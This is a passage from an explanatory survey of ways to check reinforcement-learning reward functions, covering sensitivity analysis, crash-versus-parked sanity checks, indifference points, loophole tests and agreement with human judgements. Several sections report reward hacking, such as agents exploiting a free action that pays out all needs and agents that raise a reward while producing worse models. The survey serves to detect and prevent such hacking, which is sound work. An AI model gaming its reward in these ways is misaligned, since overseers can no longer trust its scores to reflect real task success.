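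The learned reward failed in another way in a simpler environment, where two rooms are joined by a doorway and the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The first policy mostly stayed in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one. The learned reward was sometimes higher in parts of the outer room than anywhere in the inner room, and a new policy could then head for those parts. Some new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately fitted rewards, the falsely high values fell and every new policy did at least as well as its predecessor.

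These environments are simple, and the comparisons came from a program that used the true reward, not from people. Training the first policy for longer didn't significantly worsen the problem in the grid worlds. Still, McKinney and colleagues' explanation also applies to hand-tuning. Suppose the taxi designer keeps training the same policy after each change to the constants. Once the taxi drives well, the designer sees only competent drives, and the final constants may not help an untrained policy that swerves and stalls. Training a new policy from scratch, with several random seeds and preferably a second algorithm, would reveal this.

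### Trying the constants on a new task

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used a program to tune its reward, so there is a record of every attempt. The reward function encourages an agent in small grid worlds to explore by rewarding four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Each event has a weight, an amount by which it satisfies a "need", and a rate at which the need returns, which makes twelve constants in total. Two search methods each tried 120 settings on two tasks, with three training runs per task. CMA-ES concentrates on the region where earlier settings scored well, while the other method draws settings at random.

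The score is the average success rate over the course of training. Metoyer gave the best three settings from each method ten new runs per task:

| Search method | Scores during the search | Scores on new runs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

During the search, all three CMA-ES settings scored higher than the random ones, but on the new runs they all scored lower. Metoyer suggests that the search had picked settings that were partly lucky. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because the best random settings improved. Different batches also used different random seeds, so some may have had an easier test. Three runs per task were too few to choose between settings this close, and people who tune by hand often rely on even fewer.

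Metoyer then tried the better of the CMA-ES settings on a task not used in the search. It did better than the task reward alone, a standard novelty bonus and the best random setting, so constants tuned on two tasks can help on a third. But it solved the new task in only 4 of 20 runs. An earlier hand-designed reward solved it in all 20, helped by events specific to the task, such as opening the door that was locked at the start. On one of the original tasks, where both rewards used general events, the reward found by the search did better.

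A different change was far more damaging. On another of the original tasks, Metoyer added a free action that satisfied all the needs at once and so gave the agent their full reward. The agent's average success rate was 0.829 without this action and 0.136 with it. Tests on the original tasks couldn't have revealed this weakness, because those tasks didn't include the action. Success on a new task is therefore little help in predicting what will happen when the system gets new actions.

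### Varying the constants within defensible ranges

Designers can usually justify a range for a constant but rarely an exact value. A sensitivity analysis shows which conclusions hold across that range. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed this approach in 2005 for indices that rank countries. The analyst gives every doubtful choice a range, draws many random combinations, recomputes the scores for each and records how often each conclusion holds. This takes little compute when the outcomes already exist, because nothing needs retraining.

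The designer of the summary score, coverage − w × |length − t|, might consider any length weight w from 0.002 to 0.02 and any target t from 100 to 140 words defensible. If the designer draws both evenly from these ranges, the good summary beats the bad one in every combination on the tuning set. On the long reports, the good 300-word summary beats the poor 120-word one in only about 10% of combinations. The designer can therefore rely on the score to rank the summaries correctly on the tuning set, but not on the long reports.

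The correlation ratio from the study of country indices can also show which constant is responsible. To do this, the designer calculates it between each constant and the good summary's lead on the long reports, instead of between each component and the index score. The ratio is 0.97 for the length weight and about 0.03 for the target, so the designer needs a good reason for the length weight, but more work on the target would hardly help. Here the ratio measures how much uncertainty about a constant affects the lead, which is different from a component's effective weight.

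### Reweighting old runs and making new ones

Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, applied both cheap and expensive versions of this test to a current objective. *GRACE-DS* evaluates AI agents that build predictive models from tables of data, for example to predict which customers will leave a bank. While an agent works, it receives a reward with three main components:

w = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality

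Penalties can reduce this reward, and serious errors, such as using forbidden data, reduce it to zero. The task metric is the quality of the agent's final model on a hidden test. Tsymbalov and colleagues fixed the weights before comparing different ways of organising the agents' work. They justify the weights as a design priority, on the grounds that evidence of good predictions should count most.

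For the test that took little compute, they reused 3,360 existing trajectories and recalculated the rewards with 15 sets of weights. Within each of ten tasks, they then measured the rank correlation between the reward during the work and the quality of the final model.

| Weights (performance / planning / code quality) | Mean correlation | Tasks with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.239 | 9 of 10 |
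| 0.55 / 0.15 / 0.30 (default) | 0.176 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.30 / 0.15 / 0.55 | 0.134 | 7 of 10 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.050 | 6 of 10 |

These rows include the highest and lowest correlations of all 15 sets of weights, so the reward is only a weak guide to final quality under every set. It is less certain that the reward is a useful guide at all. With code quality alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.016 to 0.140, so the true average correlation could be zero.

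When Tsymbalov and colleagues swapped the weights for performance and code quality, agents instructed to maximise the reward still earned slightly more of it than ordinary agents (by 0.021 or 0.026, depending on the instructions), but their final models were still worse (by 0.050 or 0.039).

Tsymbalov and colleagues ran new episodes with each set of weights, because recalculating old rewards can't show how agents would have behaved if they had received different ones. They used one language model, five tasks and 120 episodes per set. Average final quality was 0.521 with the default weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others. None of the overall differences was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals extended about 0.05 in either direction, so the test could have missed effects of that size. The agents saw the reward only as feedback while they worked, and the weights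 could have mattered much more if engineers had trained the agents on it.

Tsymbalov and colleagues don't claim that their weights are optimal or that the ranking of workflows would stay the same after every change. Their sensitivity analysis doesn't cover the cap on penalties or the rules for detecting errors, which they treat as part of the definition of a valid result.

### A stable objective can still be wrong

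A conclusion can be stable across a range of constants and still be wrong. Suppose the designer of the summary score had considered only length weights from 0.01 to 0.02. That whole range is too high, so the poor summary of the long report would have beaten the good one in every combination.

Varying the constants also can't reveal a missing component. The summary score doesn't measure accuracy, so a summary that mentions every main point but gets half the figures wrong scores the same as an equally long and complete one with no errors, whatever the length weight and target. An analyst can test for a missing component by adding a plausible one, such as a count of factual errors, and checking whether the ranking changes.

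Conversely, a correct objective can give unstable results. In Hungry Thirsty, [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the goal exactly, yet it was the best reward for only two of the four algorithms. An algorithm that rarely finds the food gets little information from this sparse reward. If such a reward fails with a new algorithm, the designer should check whether the algorithm can find the food before changing how the reward defines the goal.

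## Does the objective rank obvious cases correctly, and how much risk does it accept?

A designer can find some faults in an objective with a simple calculation, without any training, as with the creature that stays at the water in Hungry Thirsty. For any two outcomes where people already agree which is better, the designer can calculate both scores and check that the better outcome gets the higher one.

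Knox and colleagues include this comparison in a list of eight sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the list to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Fault |
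| 2. Preference orderings | The worse of two trajectories gets the higher return | Fault |
| 3. Indifference points | Driving scores above staying parked at a crash rate people wouldn't accept | Fault |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained system keeps doing something undesirable that raises its return | Fault |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people care about | Warning |
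| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to make a training algorithm do better | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run | Warning |

### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues test how an objective ranks outcomes by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They presume that any reasonable set of stakeholders would choose the parked car.

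Many simple rewards rank obvious cases incorrectly. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe a reward that gives 1 point for each step of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes earns 3 points, while a parked car earns 0.

The taxi score with 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of 20 per collision does better, at least on short trips. A crash halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 20 = −15, which is below the parked car's 0. But a crash halfway through a 50 km trip scores 25 − 20 = 5, which is above it. A designer should therefore check the score on the longest trips the system will make, as well as on typical ones.

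Knox and colleagues could apply this test to nine of the ten papers they examined in detail, and seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. The table shows six of the nine.

| Task | Crash penalty | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | −10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Town driving, rewarded by distance | −0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
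| Roundabout | −10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, rewarded by speed | −100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The crash return for the crowd task, recalculated here from the reward formula, is −2,342. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their later results for this reward follow only from −2,342.

In the town task rewarded by speed, hitting another vehicle loses 100 points, while driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 18,000. One second in the opposite lane loses 1,000 points, ten times as much as the collision.

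Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and trip lengths, but they expect other assumptions to give the same qualitative results. That seems right for the town task rewarded by distance, which gives one point per metre. The penalties for crashing and leaving the lane total about 2 points, so even a crash after three metres would score higher than staying parked.

One wrongly ordered pair proves that the objective has a fault, but it doesn't show how serious it is. People's strong preference for the parked car suggests that this fault is serious. Knox describes searching for such mismatches as the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

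### How many kilometres per collision?

A reward can pass this test with a crash penalty just large enough to cancel half a trip's progress. Real cars crash on only a small share of trips, so a designer also needs to know how large a share the reward would tolerate. Knox and colleagues find the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

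G is the return of each trajectory, with no discounting. Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This value of p is the indifference point. If a policy succeeds more often than this, the reward ranks it above a parked car.

Knox's slides use returns of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The ordering is correct. However, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than the parked car. The indifference point is

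p = (0 + 50) / (10 + 50) = 5/6

which means five successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and the crash comes halfway, the car drives 50 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the last one. The reward therefore accepts one collision per 55 km. In general,

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

A policy can still raise its return by crashing less often, so a trained car won't necessarily crash every 55 km. But because a crash scores 60 points less than a successful trip, a riskier way of driving that earned one extra point per trip would increase the average return as long as it caused fewer than about one additional crash per 60 trips.

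The formula also works backwards. Suppose the taxi company wants at least 800,000 km per collision. That is 80,000 trip lengths, or 79,999.5 successful trips for each crash. With the parked car at 0 and a successful trip at 10, the crash must score

G(crash) = −10 × 79,999.5 = −799,995

or about −800,000. The original −50 was too small by a factor of 16,000, though it might have looked severe next to a reward of 10.

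Only two of the nine published rewards passed the ordering test. The one for driving through a crowd has an indifference point of 0.9617, which corresponds to 1.02 km per collision, and the one for crossing a junction has 0.8349, or 0.11 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 crash by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable.

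Police reports omit many minor collisions that a simulator might count, so the comparison probably overstates the gap, but it is very unlikely to do so by a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues add that one of the seven rewards that scored the crash higher is for a racing game, which shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight rewards still fail the ordering test.

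The indifference point can also depend on details outside the reward formula. At the junction, every 0.2-second step subtracts 0.01 points, so the parked car gets −1 under the 20-second time limit that Knox and colleagues used. Their paper also has a version with an obstructed view and a 60-second limit, where the parked car would get −3. If nothing else changed, the indifference point would move from a collision every 0.11 km to one every 0.05 km. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle that could lose more points by waiting than by crashing into it. With the junction's constants and no time limit, that would happen after 200 seconds.

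A designer can set the crash return by valuing every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip were worth $20 to everyone involved, and deaths were the only cost of crashes, driving would break even at one death per 5.8 million km. The designer can then ask whether the public would accept that rate, which is easier to judge than a weight on its own.

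### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

A crash return of −800,000 could describe the goal correctly and still ruin training. A new policy that crashes on half its trips would average about −400,000, while a parked car gets 0. The objective correctly scores parking above driving this badly, so training would push the policy toward staying parked, and it would then get no practice at driving.

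*DriveMind* (2025) offers some support for this objection. It compares its own driving reward with several others. One of these led to comfortable but often overly conservative driving because large safety penalties dominated the reward. Policies trained with only a collision penalty slowed almost to a standstill, but that is little evidence about the penalty's size. Without a reward for progress, a parked car gets the highest possible return however small the penalty is.

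Knox and colleagues reply that the right crash penalty for keeping a beginner policy moving depends on how well it currently drives. Suppose the reward is 10 points for success and 0 for staying parked. A policy that succeeds on half its trips and crashes on the rest scores higher than staying parked only if the crash penalty is less than 10 points. At a success rate of 90% the limit is 90 points, and at 99% it is 990. A penalty chosen to suit the beginner would therefore be far too lenient once the policy had learned to drive.

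They recommend keeping the true reward fixed at the level of risk people would accept and making early training easier in other ways. Training could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the designer could start with a small crash penalty and gradually raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Raising the penalty is a form of shaping that, unlike potential-based shaping, can change which policy is best while the penalty is below its true value, but training ends on the true reward.

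The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it, leaving a practical demonstration to future work. A policy could still stop moving if the penalty grew faster than its driving improved.

The training algorithm can also weaken a penalty without the designer noticing. Knox warns about algorithms that clip rewards, giving the example of a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision gets only −1. On a 10 km trip, the accepted risk rises from one collision per 10 million km to one per 15 km.

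Discounting has a similar effect on distant crashes. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash one minute ahead has 0.24% of its full weight, so a penalty of 800,000 counts as about 1,900. Discounting matters less for mistakes that lead to a crash within a second or two.

### The other six checks

The designer looks for unsafe shaping by asking whether each term measures a result or a method. Arriving is a result, while staying in the middle of the lane is a method. Of the 19 driving papers, 13 clearly used shaping. None of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined in detail kept the shaping separate from the true reward.

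To find loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded trajectory that contains the undesirable behaviour and editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original has a higher return than the edited version, there is probably a loophole. Suppose the taxi's designer measures progress by distance driven, and the taxi circles a block for 1 km before it stops. The trip scores 11 with the detour and 10 without it. Because the trips are otherwise identical, the detour accounts for the extra point. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers who tune by trial and error would notice and remove them.

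When a reward leaves out an attribute that matters, changes in that attribute don't affect the score. A driving reward that counts progress but not passengers' comfort, for example, doesn't penalise harsh acceleration. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers that left comfort out. They also criticise rewards that penalise every collision equally, whether the car scrapes something at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed. The reward designed for driving through a crowd avoids this problem by making the penalty grow with the square of the speed.

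Redundant attributes count the same outcome twice. For example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car. Dropping either penalty would leave something out, because collisions also hurt people and repair costs also reflect ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair costs already include it.

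The warning about trial and error applies to the hand-tuned driving rewards described earlier. The last check concerns reporting. Only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully specified its reward, discount factor, time steps and ending conditions. As the junction example shows, a reader who doesn't know the time limit can't work out how much risk a reward accepts.

### Choosing cases for other objectives

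Knox and colleagues explain how to apply the indifference test elsewhere. The designer picks a safe default that the system can always achieve, then a risky alternative with one good and one bad possible result. In a video game, the default might be finishing the level now, and the risky alternative might be looking for more points first. The player then either finishes the level with extra points or runs out of time.

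The rubric for a baby's fever can be checked the same way. The default could be an answer that only tells the parent to ring a doctor, which meets none of the three criteria and scores 0. The good result gives full advice about urgent care and fluids and scores 1.00. The bad result gives the same advice but also recommends aspirin, and scores 0.50. If doctors agree that a plain referral is better than advice that includes aspirin, the rubric ranks the default and the bad result in the wrong order.

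A larger penalty for aspirin can't fix this, because the standard formula raises every negative result to 0. The aspirin answer can at worst tie with the referral, so any chance of giving good advice makes the risk worth taking under this objective. Without that floor, the designer can choose how much risk to accept. For the expected reward to break even at one aspirin recommendation per 1,000 answers, the bad answer must score −999, since 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0. This requires a weight of −10,000 for aspirin instead of −5.

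Tsymbalov and colleagues set the reward to zero after a serious error. Doing that here would stop good advice from offsetting the aspirin error, but it would also give the aspirin answer the same score as the referral.

In driving, a parked car should score higher than a failed trip, but in some tasks a serious attempt that fails should score higher than doing nothing. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. A verifier program then tries to prove that the code satisfies them. An empty specification always passes, so it can score higher than a serious attempt that the verifier rejects. *SpecRL* therefore gives empty specifications a reward of 0. The designer has to decide the correct order of outcomes for each task before looking at the scores.

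Comparing policies with the same average outcome is also useful. Suppose one taxi service drops every passenger off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward equal to the fraction of the route completed gives both services an average of 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, so they conclude that this measure of progress needs more work.

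### Can a program do the checks?

Abouelazm and colleagues say the eight checks are hard to carry out. They consider it impractical to look by hand for undesired behaviour that the objective encourages in a domain as complex as driving, so they call for automatic validation and suggest starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios. Their complaint is fair for loopholes, since a person can't list everything a car might learn to do, but less convincing for the crash and the parked car, which take only a few lines of arithmetic to check.

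Several methods now automate the ordering test. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) calculates how often successful runs have higher returns than failed ones. This requires runs labelled as successes or failures, but no further training or true reward. *PROF* (2025) evaluates reward code written by a language model by measuring how often an expert's runs score higher than other recorded runs and copies with random noise added.

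These tests can only catch errors in the kinds of driving their examples include. Random noise makes driving clumsier, so a reward for smooth, fast progress could rank the expert first every time. The same reward could still score a trip that crashes halfway through higher than staying parked, and the tests would miss this if the recordings contained neither.

*CriticHack* (2026) checks whether robots trained with learned visual rewards handle the wrong object. It runs the untrained starting policy once, scores each attempt with the proposed reward, and compares the average scores of wrong-object failures, successes and all attempts. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could label the videos by hand if no simulator can supply the labels.

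The check predicted correctly in all nine studies that *CriticHack* reports. Training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object attempts than training on the true reward in the studies where the check predicted trouble, and no more in the others. Seven of the nine predictions came before training. The check works only if the starting policy makes the mistake at least occasionally, because otherwise there are no failures to score.

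*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes programs that detect several types of reward hacking during training. One flags behaviour whose anomaly score is above the 90th percentile of the training data, and another triggers when a correlation falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. About a tenth of the training data is above the 90th percentile by definition, so someone still has to decide which flagged cases are harmful. They could do this by comparing minimally edited trajectories.

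Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build the checks into the design process. To remove redundant terms, they draw a graph of which measurements cause which others, then use an algorithm to find the cheapest set that covers everything the designer cares about. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, if hard braking were the only cause of passengers' discomfort, the reward could measure braking and leave out discomfort. That would be cheaper than surveying passengers, but it would shift the reward from measuring a result towards measuring a method, which the shaping check is meant to detect.

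One way to set the weights is to ask people to choose between invented trajectories. Suppose a passenger thinks one harsh stop is as bad as some delay between 0 and 8 minutes. The first question is whether they would rather have a harsh stop or arrive 4 minutes later. If they choose the delay, they must think a harsh stop is worse than a 4-minute delay, so the next question uses 6 minutes. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about half a second. With more terms, each question cuts through the middle of the remaining set of possible weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

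The method doesn't ask about anything that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox consider this an advantage, but it also lets a mistaken answer go unnoticed. If the passenger misread the first question and chose the harsh stop, every later question would concern delays below 4 minutes. Repeating a few settled questions at the end would catch such errors.

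## How closely does the objective agree with people's judgements?

Most pairs of outcomes are harder to rank than the crash and the parked car. For example, two taxi drives might both end safely, but one arrives two minutes sooner and the other has gentler braking. A passenger would still prefer one of them. To check an objective on such cases, a designer can ask people to compare many pairs of outcomes, then measure how often the objective ranks a pair the same way people do.

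Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's τ, known as tau-b, that adjusts for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of trajectories that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that are in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The reward's ranking is based on the trajectories' returns, so the result also depends on the discount factor γ.

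Suppose passengers compare ten pairs of taxi drives. The taxi score agrees with them on eight pairs and reverses one. It ties the tenth, because the two drives differ only in braking that is too gentle to count as a harsh stop. Then P = 8, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, so

σ = (8 − 1) / √(10 × 9) = 7/√90 ≈ 0.74

Without ties, the coefficient is just the share of pairs in agreement minus the share reversed, as before, so 90% agreement gives 0.8.

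Many ties can make the coefficient misleading. A score that ranks one of ten pairs correctly and ties the other nine gets 1/√(10 × 1) = 0.32, while a score that ranks six correctly and four incorrectly gets only 0.20. Objectives with thresholds or floors, such as the rubric formula that raises negative results to 0, can produce many ties. The four counts are therefore worth reporting along with the coefficient.

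People can also compare policies that each have several possible outcomes. The reward ranks these policies by their average return. Muslimani and colleagues use Knox's example reward, which ranks a policy that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The risky policy, a successful trip, a parked car and a crash form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them correctly and only this one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

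### Rescaling and shaping

Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the goal, so neither should change the coefficient.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the coefficient, because it multiplies every return by the same number. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for runs that never end, adding a constant b to every reward also leaves the coefficient unchanged, because it adds b/(1 − γ) to every return. In such runs, shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), from the return, which is the same amount for both trajectories if they start in the same state. When people compare policies instead of trajectories, both policies must draw their starting states from the same distribution.

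Shaping can reverse the ranking of two drives if they start in different states. Suppose the taxi's potential is minus its distance from the destination in kilometres. One drive starts 3 km away and has a return of 10, and another starts 8 km away and has a return of 7. If both arrive and there is no discounting, shaping adds 3 to the first return and 8 to the second. The returns become 13 and 15, so the second drive now ranks higher.

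Real runs end, which weakens the guarantee. A constant added to every step adds more to the score of a longer run, and shaping leaves a fraction of the final state's potential in the score. In the Hungry Thirsty grid world, where an episode lasts 200 steps, that fraction is 13% at γ = 0.99, enough to reverse the ranking of two runs with close scores. A designer can avoid these problems by comparing runs that have the same length and starting state, and by setting the potential to zero at the end.

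Because the coefficient ignores scale, it can't detect a reward that is too large or too small for the training algorithm to learn from.

### Choosing and tuning rewards with the coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. The participants studied an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then repeatedly chose between two rewards. They chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a chart of where the rankings differed. Muslimani and colleagues report the improvement as 41%, and 82% of participants found the information in the conditions with the coefficient most useful.

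The study is small, with four choices per person in each condition. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the number of fed steps in each trajectory instead of asking a person, and they used the same task metric to decide which reward was better. The results therefore show that practitioners can use the coefficient well when the judgements behind it are perfect.

The rewards in each pair also differed fairly widely. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward spent an average of fewer than 2 of 200 steps fed, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. Three participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient. A designer choosing between weights of 0.5 and 0.7 has a harder problem.

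A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task and human judgements. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs. All the participants could see the return their weights gave each run in a pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

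Policies trained on the rewards of the six people who included the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five people and 100% for the simulator's default reward. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

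Participants without the coefficient could have counted the agreements on their own, so the benefit probably came from having a single number to improve. Tuning still took a lot of work. Participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

### Learning the weights from judgements

A program could do this tuning, but the coefficient changes only when a pair switches order. Most small changes to a weight therefore have no effect on it, which leaves a training algorithm with nothing to follow. The follow-up replaces it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

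average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, the average approaches the ordinary coefficient for pairs without ties. The program searches for the reward that maximises this average.

The usual method of learning from preferences, cross-entropy, has a penalty that keeps growing the more strongly a reward contradicts a judgement. A few mistaken judgements can therefore have a large effect. With Soft-TAC, no pair can contribute a loss of more than 2. If a pair's loss is L with the correct judgement, it is 2 − L with the judgement reversed. When a judge makes a mistake with probability η, the expected loss is

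(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

For any η below one half, this is lowest when L is 0, just as it would be without mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues use this to prove that random mistakes don't change which reward is best. The proof assumes that α is very large and that some available reward matches all the correct judgements. It applies to the average over unlimited data and doesn't cover judges who consistently get one kind of outcome wrong.

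The experimental results are mixed. In Lunar Lander, rewards learned from the 148 judgements with Soft-TAC led to successful landings in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for cross-entropy. This difference could be due to chance. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two methods used about 5,700 pairs per judge and reached average returns of 1,011 and 991, compared with 2,540 for training on the true reward.

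Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the program had to learn the weight for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set the weight at 7.0, compared with 0.5 for cross-entropy and 1.0 in the default reward. The average best lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default. However, the researchers generated the preferences used for learning by comparing lap times, so the experiment didn't test whether Soft-TAC could learn from human judgements.

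### How many judgements are enough?

Agreeing with people on 8 out of 10 pairs is weak evidence that an objective matches their judgements. Coin tosses would do at least that well 5.5% of the time, and trying many settings makes it more likely that one of them will do so by luck. Even for a single objective chosen in advance, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100 pairs, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%, or a coefficient between 0.42 and 0.75.

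Comparing two versions of an objective takes more judgements than measuring how well one version agrees with people. Suppose one version agrees with people on 80% of pairs and the other on 75%, and they differ from each other on 15% of pairs. A designer would need about 450 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in agreement at the usual 5% significance level.

Ranking 12 trajectories produces 66 pairs, but they aren't independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. For random rankings of 12 trajectories, Kendall's coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.22, about the same as for 20 independent pairs.

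In Hungry Thirsty, a dozen trajectories were often sufficient to rank rewards by their coefficients. Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficients of 54 rewards on small sets of trajectories and compared the results with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12, which means that about 91% of pairs of rewards kept their order. It was 0.93 for sets of 25 and 0.98 for sets of 100.

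*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It describes a system in which a language model writes ten rewards in each round. The system keeps the five with the highest coefficients and trains an agent on each. A model that can process video and driving data then compares all ten pairs of agents, and the system uses its judgements to calculate the coefficients in later rounds. This version of the coefficient does not adjust for ties.

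To check whether the coefficients had been useful, Ma and colleagues pooled 400 judgements from ten repetitions of the experiment. They calculated coefficients from random subsets of different sizes and used them to predict which of two rewards had produced the preferred agent. The predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 judgements or more. The original experiments had collected only 10 per round over four rounds, so even in the last round the system chose rewards using just 30 judgements. Ma and colleagues concede that this step probably didn't help much.

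Three of the system's ten final agents still finished higher on average than GT Sophy, an agent trained on a reward that experts designed. But this result is little evidence for the coefficient, because the system also trained several agents per round and used a person's feedback on the best one.

The Hungry Thirsty figures measure how stable the coefficient is, using error-free rankings of trajectories chosen to include poor, middling and good behaviour. The Gran Turismo study tested how well the coefficient predicted the results of training, using imperfect judgements of agents that all had the same goal. Hand-tuning is usually closer to the Gran Turismo case. The figure of 100 comes from a single racing task and may be optimistic, because the judgements used to calculate the coefficients were also among the 400 used to test them.

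### Distance from a reference reward

Researchers who already have a reward they trust can compare another reward with it directly, without collecting judgements or training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) presents the best-known method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step is to adjust both rewards to remove any potential-based shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

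R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from a dataset, and E is the average over these draws. If R includes the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first term in the brackets contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes Φ(s), which cancel the shaping terms. The remaining averages of Φ cancel one another.

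The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and turn it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance defined in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale, offset or shaping, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The paper also proves that this distance limits how far the best policy for one reward can fall short of the best possible score under the other.

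Because EPIC combines states at random, it evaluates rewards on moves that could never happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A reward learned from real moves may give almost any value to such moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are possible, or nearly so. The table gives the paper's results for a simulated robot arm, for which a policy trained on the true reward had an average return of 82.4.

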